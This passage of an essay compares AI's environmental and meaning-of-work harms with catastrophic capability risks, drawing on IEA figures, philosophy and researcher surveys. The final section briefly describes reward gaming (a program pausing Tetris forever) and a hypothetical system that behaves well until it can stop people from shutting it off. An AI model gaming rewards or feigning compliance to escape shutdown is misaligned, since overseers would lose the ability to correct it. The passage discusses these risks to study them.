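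According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, the electricity for all data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions in 2024, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. If AI's electricity is about as carbon-intensive as the rest, AI alone causes roughly 0.2%. The IEA's main projection is that the data-centre share will reach 1% by 2030, or 1.4% with high growth. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's newer outlook projects a 70% rise in these emissions by 2030. Emissions would therefore grow a little more slowly than electricity use. The fuel varies greatly by region. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, by 2030 gas is likely to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States and coal about half of it in China, while renewables supply nearly 70% for data centres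 in the European Union.

The IEA says fears that AI will speed up climate change "appear overstated", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Several other uses of electricity are growing by more. The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres would add 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* gives 651 TWh for air conditioning, 838 for electric vehicles and 1,936 for industry. But unlike electric vehicles, which replace petrol, data centres usually don't replace anything that burns fuel. The IEA also expects emissions to rise by 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation.

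### Why a tiny figure per question fits a large total

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), who all work at Google, made the best measurement of a single query's energy and water use in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant, including idle ones kept ready for busy periods, and added the power used for cooling. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

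The figure leaves out training, the networks that carry the question to Google and the user's own device. It is also a median, so half of all prompts use more, and a few very long ones could pull the average well above it. Google's carbon figure uses *market-based* accounting, which lets a company count renewable electricity it has bought under contract against its emissions even when a gas plant is supplying the local grid. Water figures depend even more on what is counted. Google counted cooling water at its data centres, while a life-cycle assessment by Mistral, a French AI company, of its own model gave 45 millilitres per response, more than 150 times Google's figure.

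Even so, questions like these cannot account for most of AI's electricity use. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, everyone on Earth would have to send about 240 prompts a day to use 175 TWh in a year. If simple AI queries replaced all web searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, according to the IEA.

Much of the electricity goes to training and to heavier tasks. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short answer. If a programmer asks 20 ordinary questions in a day, the answers take about 5 watt-hours in total. A single agent task that needs a thousand times the energy of one question takes about 240 watt-hours, roughly fifty times as much as all 20 questions together. Asking a chatbot for a recipe therefore uses too little energy to feel guilty about, but it doesn't follow that AI's total energy use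 is trivial.

### The rebound effect

Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google researcher David Patterson and colleagues argued in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink". Luccioni and colleagues reply that greater efficiency can increase total energy use, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s. When steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal because steam power was now worth using for more things.

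A *rebound effect* is any rise in use that reduces the saving from greater efficiency. *Jevons' paradox* is the extreme case, in which the rise outweighs the saving. *Expert Assessment* (2025) distinguishes direct rebound, where people use the more efficient system more, from indirect rebound, where they spend the saved time or money on something else that uses resources. A firm that cuts its legal bills with AI and spends the difference on business flights causes indirect rebound.

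The size of the direct effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the price of using AI falls in step with the energy each use takes, and that for small changes a 1% fall in price increases use by ε%. Then

total energy ∝ (energy per use)^(1 − ε)

If engineers halve the energy per use, the result depends on ε:

- at ε = 0.5, use rises by 41% and total energy falls by 29%, not the 50% the engineers might have hoped for;
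- at ε = 1, use doubles and total energy stays the same;
- at ε = 1.5, use nearly triples and total energy rises by 41%.

Nobody has a reliable value of ε for AI. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused centres used 50% more electricity, the amount of AI work must have risen about fifteenfold. The growth so far looks like Jevons' paradox, but people also used AI more because it had become more capable, and investors were paying for new data centres in the hope of future profits. To establish the paradox, we would need to know how much electricity AI would have used if its efficiency had not improved.

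During the dot-com boom of the early 2000s, analysts also predicted a steep rise in computing's energy use, but those predictions failed, partly because data centres became much more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and reasonably answer that AI need not follow it.

Masley observes in *Jevons' Paradox* that the extra use caused by rebound normally means people are getting more of something they value, though many discussions treat the paradox as a negative. Whether the extra use is worth its emissions depends on what it is for. A government that wants lower emissions still can't rely on efficiency alone. Cleaner electricity reduces the emissions from each use whatever the value of ε.

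### Whether AI will cut more emissions than it causes

AI can also save energy and reduce emissions. It can spot methane leaks in satellite images, and the IEA estimates that better control of heating and cooling could save around 10% of a building's energy. If existing applications like these spread widely, they could prevent 1,400 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, about four times what all data centres would emit that year in the agency's main projection. On these figures, AI would prevent more emissions than data centres produce even if only a little over a quarter of the savings happened.

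The IEA itself warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Rebound effects could also reduce the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew people away from trains.

The comparison also leaves out AI's effect on the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that the economic growth AI brings could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that people and firms consume. The two effects are about the same size, so it is uncertain whether together they would raise or lower energy use.

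AI also helps companies find and extract fossil fuels. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal between Microsoft and Exxon Mobil that was meant to increase oil production by 50,000 barrels a day. Burning a barrel releases a little over 0.4 tonnes of CO₂, so the extra oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes a year, more than 4% of the emissions the world's data centres caused in 2024. The net increase would be smaller if some of that oil replaced oil from elsewhere. Estimates of emissions from data-centre electricity would not include the emissions from burning this oil. According to *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026), cheaper extraction can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them.

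So AI may well cut more emissions than it causes, but only if governments and firms make that happen. This possibility is also a weak defence of the current boom in data-centre construction, because the estimated saving of 1,400 million tonnes would come from existing applications, without breakthroughs from future models. A country could adopt the building controls and leak detectors without tripling the electricity it uses for AI.

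### Strain on a local grid

Data centres' share of electricity use can be far higher in one county than the global 1.5% or 3%, because companies build them close together. Northern Virginia, near Washington, has the world's largest cluster. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the IEA's November outlook, the capacity that developers plan to add there far exceeds the peak demand the grid can currently support, but they will not build all of it.

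That creates another problem, because a utility has to decide what to build before it knows how much demand there will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new lines and power stations for one data centre cost $100 million a year, and the utility sets a price per unit that would recover this if the centre ran as planned. The centre then uses half the expected electricity and pays $50 million. If the other $50 million falls on 500,000 households, each pays $100 a year for equipment it did not need. The IEA notes that data centres often ask for larger connections than they use at first. A regulator could avoid the problem by making the centre pay for the capacity it reserves. Where a grid has power to spare, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs.

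Water causes similar disputes. In February, residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, protested about the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The planned centre at Piaseczno could draw 286 cubic metres of water a day, enough for about 1.1 billion prompts at Google's rate of five drops each. The harm per user would be negligible, but the town would still have to supply the water.

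### What would make this harm a priority

One reason to give environmental harm high priority is its certainty. Data centres already use power and water, and we can observe this without a theory of future AI. But a harm can be certain and still be small, and projections are less certain than present figures because they depend on efficiency, demand and investors' willingness to keep funding AI.

Persistence is a better reason. Something like a fifth to a third of the CO₂ that people emit today will still be in the air in a thousand years, so it will affect people who never had any benefit from the AI it powered. The amounts are small, however. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes a year, the IEA's projection for 2035, for twenty years, they would add 7 billion tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the world by about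 0.45 °C, which makes the contribution of all data centres about 0.003 °C. (Turning that into money or deaths takes further assumptions.)

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre lasts no longer in the atmosphere than a tonne from a cement works. Persistence is therefore a reason to give climate change high priority, and to give AI's emissions a share of that priority in proportion to their size. For a donor, the best way to reduce AI's emissions may be to support cleaner electricity in general, which would also cut emissions from other uses of electricity, such as air conditioning and the motors in cement works.

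This calculation leaves out how unequally the burdens are spread. The person who benefits from a video generator may live a continent away from the mine, the strained grid and the landfill. Harm that is small on average worldwide can still be serious for a few communities, and those communities may have claims of their own against the companies, even if the global total is small.

All these reasons concern harm to people. Some philosophers think that damage to nature can be bad even if it harms nobody.

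### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) described the last person alive after the collapse of the world. Before he dies, this man destroys every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. No human will suffer from what he does. Routley thought that the man plainly does wrong, and that an ethics concerned only with harm to people cannot explain why.

On a *human-centred* view, nature matters only for what it does for people, such as feeding them or giving them somewhere beautiful to walk. On this view, the forest stops mattering once the last man no longer needs it. Defenders can still say that his act reveals a cruel or arrogant character, but that is a criticism of him and doesn't explain what the world loses.

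On a *sentience-centred* view, every being that can feel matters morally. He does wrong by killing the animals, since even a painless death takes away any good experiences they would have had. But if every animal were already dead and he burned down the last forest, he would do no wrong on this view, because no being that can feel would lose anything.

On a *nature-centred* view, burning the forest is still wrong, because living things, species or whole ecosystems have value in themselves. Many people share the sense that it is wrong, but that reaction may be less reliable than it feels. It is hard to imagine a forest that no one will ever see, and our habits of judgement come from a world where burning forests hurts others. A sceptic can say that people are reacting to that ordinary world rather than the one Routley described.

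These views also differ on how bad human extinction would be. If only people matter, it would destroy everything of value on Earth. On a sentience-centred view, the surviving animals would still matter, and their lives could go better or worse without us. The end of factory farming would count as a gain, to be weighed against the loss of every human life. If nature has value in itself, some value would survive an engineered pandemic that killed everyone and left the forests standing, though the loss would still be terrible.

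Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns half the value of life on Earth to people and half to nature, and counts only what exists today. A 1% chance of that pandemic killing everyone then has the same expected loss as the certain destruction of 1% of nature, because each is half a per cent of the total value.

AI's direct use of land is far smaller than that. In a sunny place, a hectare of solar farm yields about one gigawatt-hour a year, so supplying all 950 TWh that data centres may use in 2030 would take about 9,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Cyprus and less than 0.01% of the world's land. Mines, water use and warming add to the damage, and a mine in the only habitat of a rare species could do harm far out of proportion to its area. But on these terms, a nature-centred view would rank AI's environmental effects above the risk of human extinction only if it gave people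 very little weight or extinction a very low probability.

How people die out also matters. A pandemic might leave most other species unharmed, but an AI system that escaped human control and kept building power stations and data centres after people were gone could destroy the rest of nature, as Routley's last man set out to do. Someone who values nature for its own sake therefore has an additional reason to fear such a system.

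## Meaning: what people may lose when AI does their work

If a government taxed those who profit from AI and repaid a displaced translator all her lost income, she might still miss the work. Some of what she misses may be ordinary enjoyment, which she could find elsewhere. But she may also have felt that her days mattered because readers depended on her, and a monthly payment doesn't make anyone depend on her. The seriousness of this loss is harder to assess than a fall in wages, partly because philosophers disagree about what meaning is.

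### What makes a life meaningful

Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life has meaning when a person is actively engaged in things that she loves and that are worth loving. On Wolf's view, both conditions are necessary. A man who gives his life to collecting bottle tops probably gets little meaning from it, even if he loves it. A surgeon who saves lives every week but doesn't care about her work also lacks meaning.

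Thaddeus Metz, in *Meaning in Life* (2013), would disagree about the surgeon. He thinks meaning comes from using one's reason well on matters fundamental to human life, such as justice, knowledge and art, which a person can do while bored. The difference matters if AI takes over the parts of a programmer's job that she loved and she stops caring about the rest, even though it is as valuable as before. Wolf would say that her work no longer gives her life meaning, while Metz would say that it still does. They would probably agree that a man gets no meaning from happily writing reports all day if his firm's software rewrites them from scratch every night, because his work achieves nothing.

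Meaning is therefore different from happiness. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child may be miserable and still be doing something meaningful. Meaning is also different from having a job or an income, since a retired volunteer may find plenty of meaning without a wage, and a well-paid consultant may think his job is pointless. Most of the available data are about life satisfaction, motivation or boredom, so they are only indirect evidence about meaning.

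### What work gives people besides pay

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four things that people want from work in addition to wages:

- *excellence*, which means developing a skill or achieving something with it;
- *social contribution*, or doing something useful for others;
- *community*, the experience of doing things together with people one meets more or less as equals;
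- *social recognition*, or the esteem of other people.

A job can provide one of these goods without the others. Gheaus and Herzog give the example of a lonely gravedigger, who knows that society needs her work although she has no colleagues and gets no praise. Workers who make cheap ornaments may have a strong community even though their products are trivial. AI could remove one good from a job and leave the others. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts is still useful to readers but may have less chance to use her skill.

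Money can't buy these goods directly, and people who work long hours have little time to look for them outside work. Gheaus and Herzog therefore think the distribution of these goods is a matter of justice, like the distribution of pay.

Philosophers also disagree about which good of work matters most. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating social contribution. It argues that, for the most part, people will want self-realisation through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, the main question about AI is whether others still need what a person does, and it matters less whether her work is still difficult.

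### The argument from achievement

The best-developed argument that AI threatens meaning is about achievement:

1. To achieve something, a person must make a real difference to the result through her own effort or skill.
2. When AI does the work, or tells people how to do it, their effort and skill make much less difference.
3. So people achieve less through their work.
4. Achievement is an important source of meaning, and many people find much of theirs at work.
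5. So AI takes away an important source of meaning.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, defend an argument of this kind. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person, rather than luck, brought it about, how much she put into it, and how freely she chose to do it. A lottery winner helped cause her wealth by buying the ticket, but she hardly achieved it. Danaher and Nyholm think automation can weaken all of these except free choice. They call the result an *achievement gap*, where something good happens and no person can take much credit for it. It mirrors the better-known "responsibility gap", where a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

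A worker whom a machine replaces can no longer achieve anything in that job. For those who keep their jobs, how much they can achieve depends largely on how they share the work with the machine. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build still does the creative part. The mechanic who keeps the robots running does necessary but less valuable work, like a touring musician's road crew. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm has almost nothing left to plan. Even designers can lose some of the achievement. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, found moves that surprised its programmers, so they could not claim those moves as theirs.

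The weakest step is the claim that people's effort makes less difference. Danaher and Nyholm grant that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement. An astronomer sees far more with a telescope than without one, and we still credit her with her discoveries. AI may take over a biologist's routine measurements and let her attempt a harder problem. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that most workers will get something better to do, but that is a forecast about how employers will use AI. A published reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, argues that their claim is much less worrying than the general concerns about automation, because it rests on "several conceptual ambiguities". Their argument gives good reason to expect achievement gaps in some jobs, but to show that people will achieve less overall, they would also have to count the achievements that AI makes possible.

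Their opening example also fits the argument poorly, because being outperformed by an AI system doesn't take away a person's achievement in the way that being replaced by one does. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, explaining that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. But AlphaGo had never played his tournament games for him, and his skill mattered as much as before to whether he beat a human opponent. He had lost the chance to be the best there is. That may have been a real loss, but very few people ever had that chance.

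### A world that no longer needs effort

Danaher and Nyholm suggest, as one remedy, that people seek achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, but they warn that automation could open achievement gaps there too. Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he supposes that AI is safe, people share its wealth, and technology can do nearly everything that physics allows.

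In such a world nobody needs to work for a living, which Bostrom calls *shallow redundancy*. People usually imagine they would then get fit, learn languages and raise children. But if a pill could keep a person fit and a machine could put French directly into her brain, she would have no practical reason to go to the gym or study verbs. If a robot were also better at bringing up her child, she would not be needed even for parenting. Bostrom calls this *deep redundancy*, because it extends to activities people now see as a refuge from work.

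He doesn't conclude that life there would be bad. People could still have intense pleasure and rich experiences, such as contemplating beauty or understanding deep truths. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that require their own effort, as a climber does when she refuses to take the cable car. Some purposes would also survive because of ties to other people. If a woman's late father asked her to look after his garden herself, a robot could not fulfil that wish for her, even if it were the better gardener.

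Deep redundancy is very different from a translator losing clients in 2026. It also presupposes that humanity has already avoided the catastrophes people fear from AI, so it is a weak reason to put meaning ahead of those risks now. The book is more useful for considering what would be missing if poverty and unemployment were not part of the problem.

### Games, crafts and care

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there because they make the game possible. Carrying it would be more efficient, but it would defeat the purpose. So AI cannot make golf pointless by being good at it, and games would still offer achievement in a world where nobody's effort was necessary. Suits thought that people in a utopia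 would have nothing left to do but play games.

Danaher uses this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks much paid work is bad for people and would welcome its end. He argues that a life of games and other freely chosen pursuits could be good. Players can develop skills, show courage and make friends even though the outcome doesn't matter to the rest of the world.

But Suits himself saw a difficulty. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people discover that they have been playing games all along, and decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. Games can supply excellence, community and recognition, three of the goods that Gheaus and Herzog list, but little social contribution. If a chess club closes, only the people who liked playing there are worse off. Anyone who agrees with *Good Work* will think that games leave out the most important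 thing.

Crafts do a little better, because other people may want the product. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a furniture factory where machines build the tables and people add carvings of their own design. They mention a real company that finishes each piece of furniture with hand-drawn artwork. Buyers pay for a human touch, which a faster machine still cannot supply. Demand is limited, however, because most people buying a table want a cheap one.

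Care and friendship are hard to automate for a different reason. When a man visits a friend in hospital, she values the visit partly because he is the one who came. A robot that made better conversation would not have given her the same thing. Because this kind of contribution depends on who makes it, it can survive even if machines do every task better. It could still decline if people came to prefer AI companions, which take less effort than friends do.

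### A chess player, a nurse and a translator

Computers have been better than the best humans at chess since the late 1990s, and people still play it, pay to watch it and spend years getting better at it. An amateur who beats a rival at her club has achieved as much as she would have in 1950. But if her rival wins by secretly consulting a chess program, everyone agrees that he has achieved nothing, because he owes the win to the program. Suits's reply works for most players, but one who wanted to be the first to understand a difficult opening has a stronger complaint, since a program can now analyse it overnight.

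AI affects different parts of a nurse's work differently. If it writes up her records and she spends the time saved with patients, her job may become more meaningful. If the hospital instead gives her more patients and has software decide whom she sees and when, her job becomes more like the warehouse worker's. The need for care gives her some protection, because a frightened patient may want a person there. But if a machine could one day relieve pain better than she could, keeping it out of the ward to preserve her sense of purpose would make patients suffer for her benefit.

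The translator is the most vulnerable of the three. She can still translate poems at home for the love of it and keep up her skill, but the people who relied on her to translate manuals and contracts no longer need her. Some readers of novels may still want a human translator, as some buyers want hand-carved furniture, but perhaps too few to support her and her colleagues.

Her loss is also a gain for readers, who could not read the text without her and now can. A doctor who has spent her life treating malaria might feel purposeless if the disease disappeared, but it would be strange of her to wish it back. Being needed is good for the person who helps, but the need is usually bad for the person who has it. So her loss is a reason to help her find something else worth doing, but only a weak reason to keep readers dependent on her.

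### What happens to people without work

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had much more free time but did less than before. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run.

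This counts against the idea that hobbies alone will fill the gap. But the villagers were also very poor, and some had exhausted their unemployment benefits, so hunger and worry could explain much of their apathy.

Later research separates the effect of losing work from the effect of losing money. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) used several years of survey data on West German men to compare each man's life satisfaction when he was employed and when he was unemployed. Unemployment lowered it by far more than the lost income could explain. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Andrew Clark and colleagues estimate that unemployment in Britain lowers life satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, beyond any effect of lower income. They estimate that halving someone's income lowers it by less than 0.2 points. On these estimates, if the translator loses her job and half her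 income, a government that fully replaces the income would reverse less than a quarter of the drop in her life satisfaction.

People don't fully get used to unemployment. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that life satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed, then partly recovered. On average, it stayed below its old level even after they found new jobs.

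These results show that many people lose more than money when they lose a job, but what they miss may not be the work itself. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. The most likely explanation is that people expect someone of working age to have a job but don't expect this of a pensioner, so retiring ended the shame of being unemployed. If AI made it normal for 40-year-olds not to work, their shame might fade too. Unemployment data may therefore overstate how much people would suffer in a rich society that shared its leisure. The data better reflect the situation of the translator, who has lost her job while her neighbours have kept theirs.

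### What happens to people who work with AI

Most people affected by AI still have a job, and experiments have begun to test what using it does to them. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published in Scientific Reports. About 3,500 participants did office tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while the rest did both without help. Those who had used AI reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) and a 20% increase in boredom.

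The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of the work. A simpler possibility is that writing an email alone feels tedious after watching a machine write one in seconds. Either way, the experiments cover only a couple of short tasks, and half an hour of boredom is weak evidence that people would lose their sense of purpose.

A newer experiment varied who was in charge. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, on the next. They assigned each student at random to one of three ways of sharing the work:

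- the AI produced the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and the student only approved or rejected them;
- the student produced the ideas and outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing;
- the student and the AI worked together at every stage.

Students who only approved the AI's work were the least satisfied. Raters also found their stories less interesting, scoring them 4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for the stories the same group had written alone. The three arrangements took about the same time, so leaving the creative decisions to students did not slow the work. Hosanagar and Ahn told the approvers not to contribute any ideas, which is stricter than most real jobs. Even so, the result supports Danaher and Nyholm's distinction between directing a machine and following one.

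Other findings are more favourable to AI. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* (2026) cites reviews and experiments in which AI mostly raised students' motivation, perhaps because immediate help makes a hard task feel manageable. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) links working with AI to greater engagement, partly through a stronger sense that the work is meaningful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (2026) reviews research suggesting that employees find work more meaningful when they take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. This fits the story-writing result and would explain why studies of "using AI" in general reach different conclusions.

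Working with AI may weaken people's sense of community even where it doesn't reduce their motivation. *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)* (2025) reports a scenario experiment in which participants in the AI group scored 2.87 for loneliness, compared with 2.50 for those working independently. The difference accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in people's answers, and responses to a scenario may not match what people feel after a year in a real office.

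### Whether meaning is the state's business

Many liberals think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. On this view, it may give citizens money, schooling and rights, which are useful in almost any way of life, but shouldn't favour people who want fulfilling work over people who want to surf. The philosopher Richard Arneson once rejected a right to meaningful work because it would privilege job satisfaction over other equally worthwhile goods, but he has since changed his mind.

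Gheaus and Herzog reply that present labour markets already favour people who care mainly about pay. They recognise that this alone doesn't defeat the objection, because neutrality is about a government's reasons for a law rather than the law's effects. They therefore depart modestly from neutrality by accepting that the goods of work improve people's lives, at least when people want them. A stricter liberal could still support shorter working hours or a basic income, since free time and money are useful whatever one wants from life. A basic income would weaken the case for regulating jobs, as Gheaus and Herzog agree, because people could afford to leave bad ones, but it would not make anyone need the translator's work.

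The political philosopher Michael Sandel calls this missing element *contributive justice*, the recognition of what a person contributes to society. In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he traces much of the anger behind populism to working people's sense that those who manage money get the rewards and the prestige. If he is right, even a government that takes no position on what makes a life good has a reason to care about such recognition, because its citizens' resentment affects everyone.

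The Catholic Church rejects neutrality about work. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, treats work as part of human dignity and warns against making it a goal to replace more and more human work with technology. Pope Leo XIV followed it with an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The date connects AI with the church's older teaching about labour. Someone who doesn't share the theology can still agree that a job has value beyond its wage, but will want evidence that people suffer without one.

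That evidence is strongest for people who lose their jobs, and finding other work quickly would prevent much of their suffering. A policy that helps them do so would reduce both the economic harm and the loss of meaning, which strengthens the case for it. For people who keep their jobs, employers can cheaply prevent some of the loss by leaving them the decisions that require judgement. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, this also produced better stories, but the experiment used an old model. Once AI makes those decisions better than people do, an employer who leaves them to staff will accept worse work for the workers' sake, and someone will be worse off as a result.

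## The argument for putting capability risks first

If AI costs a translator her job, adds slightly to global warming or leaves a programmer bored, people can still do something about it afterwards. They can tax the winners, build cleaner power stations or redesign the job. After extinction there would be nobody left to repair anything. This difference is central to the case for putting capability risks first, which has four premises and a conclusion:

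1. There is more than a negligible chance that powerful AI systems will cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction.
2. The loss would be vast and, in the worst cases, irreversible.
3. People can make such a catastrophe less likely by working to prevent it.
4. They are doing too little of this work now.
5. So more effort on capability risks would do a great deal of good, and more than the same effort on structural effects.

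### What AI researchers expect

No AI catastrophe has happened, so support for the first premise comes from arguments about how one could happen and from experts' estimates of how likely one is.

The best-known argument is about loss of control. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and it is hard to design a reward that captures exactly what they want. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another program that had learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. These mistakes did no harm because people could switch the programs off. A far more capable system might work out that it could not reach its goal if people switched it off, and behave well until it could stop them.

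The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. This time the median was 10% and the mean 18%, from 1,489 answers, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site Smartmania.

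The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2023 survey, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question, but these add little independent evidence because the models learned from what people have written.

Well-known researchers disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Hinton at 10% to 20%. Some of the researchers' estimates cover different periods or assume different conditions. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), which is a much stronger claim than 10% with no time limit. According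 to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can matter a lot. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. But even strong self-selection would not make the researchers' estimates negligible. If the nonrespondents would have averaged only 1%, combining them with the respondents, who averaged 18%, would still give a mean of 2.7% (0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 1%).

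Experts think AI could well cause catastrophes short of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Covid-19 was far worse than that, so these answers are weak evidence about extinction.

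None of this establishes that the risk is 5% or 10%, and some critics, such as Khlaaf in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, object that nobody can test such predictions. But the first premise can hold even if the risk is much lower. The economic calculations below mostly assume a risk of about 1% over the next decade or two.

### Whether effort helps, and whether there is enough of it

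Hinton doubts that anyone can solve the problem, which challenges the third premise, but effort can reduce a risk without removing it. Shulman and Thornley recommend public money for alignment, for research into what happens inside AI models, and for designing rules and institutions. Governments could also slow development to give this research time to catch up. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

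Nobody has measured how much any of this lowers the chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. This premise has the least direct evidence of the four.

There is a good economic reason to expect the fourth premise to be true. When one country pays to make AI safer, every country benefits. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if its government counts only its own citizens, it ignores about 96% of the lives its spending could save. Companies have even weaker incentives, because their owners keep the profits from a new model while everyone shares the risk. If several companies could release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent only about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic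 risks from AI, though spending has almost certainly grown since.

### The longtermist route

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The death tolls are nearly the same, but he thought the second war would be far worse, because no later generation would exist.

*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A calculation in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) shows why many longtermists care so much about extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million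 lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8).

Toby Ord brought the argument to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. He got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI in that time by a 20% chance that it would lead to such a catastrophe.

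Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. If they are right, even a large fall in wages matters little compared with a small change in the chance of extinction, unless the fall also affects the far future. Capability risks would then come first with little further argument.

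Many people deny that it is a loss if someone never comes into existence. A couple who decide against a third child do not seem to harm that child. Another objection, from Shulman and Thornley, is that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They think no democratic government could keep voters' support for such a policy. That is a good reason for governments not to rely on the argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is false.

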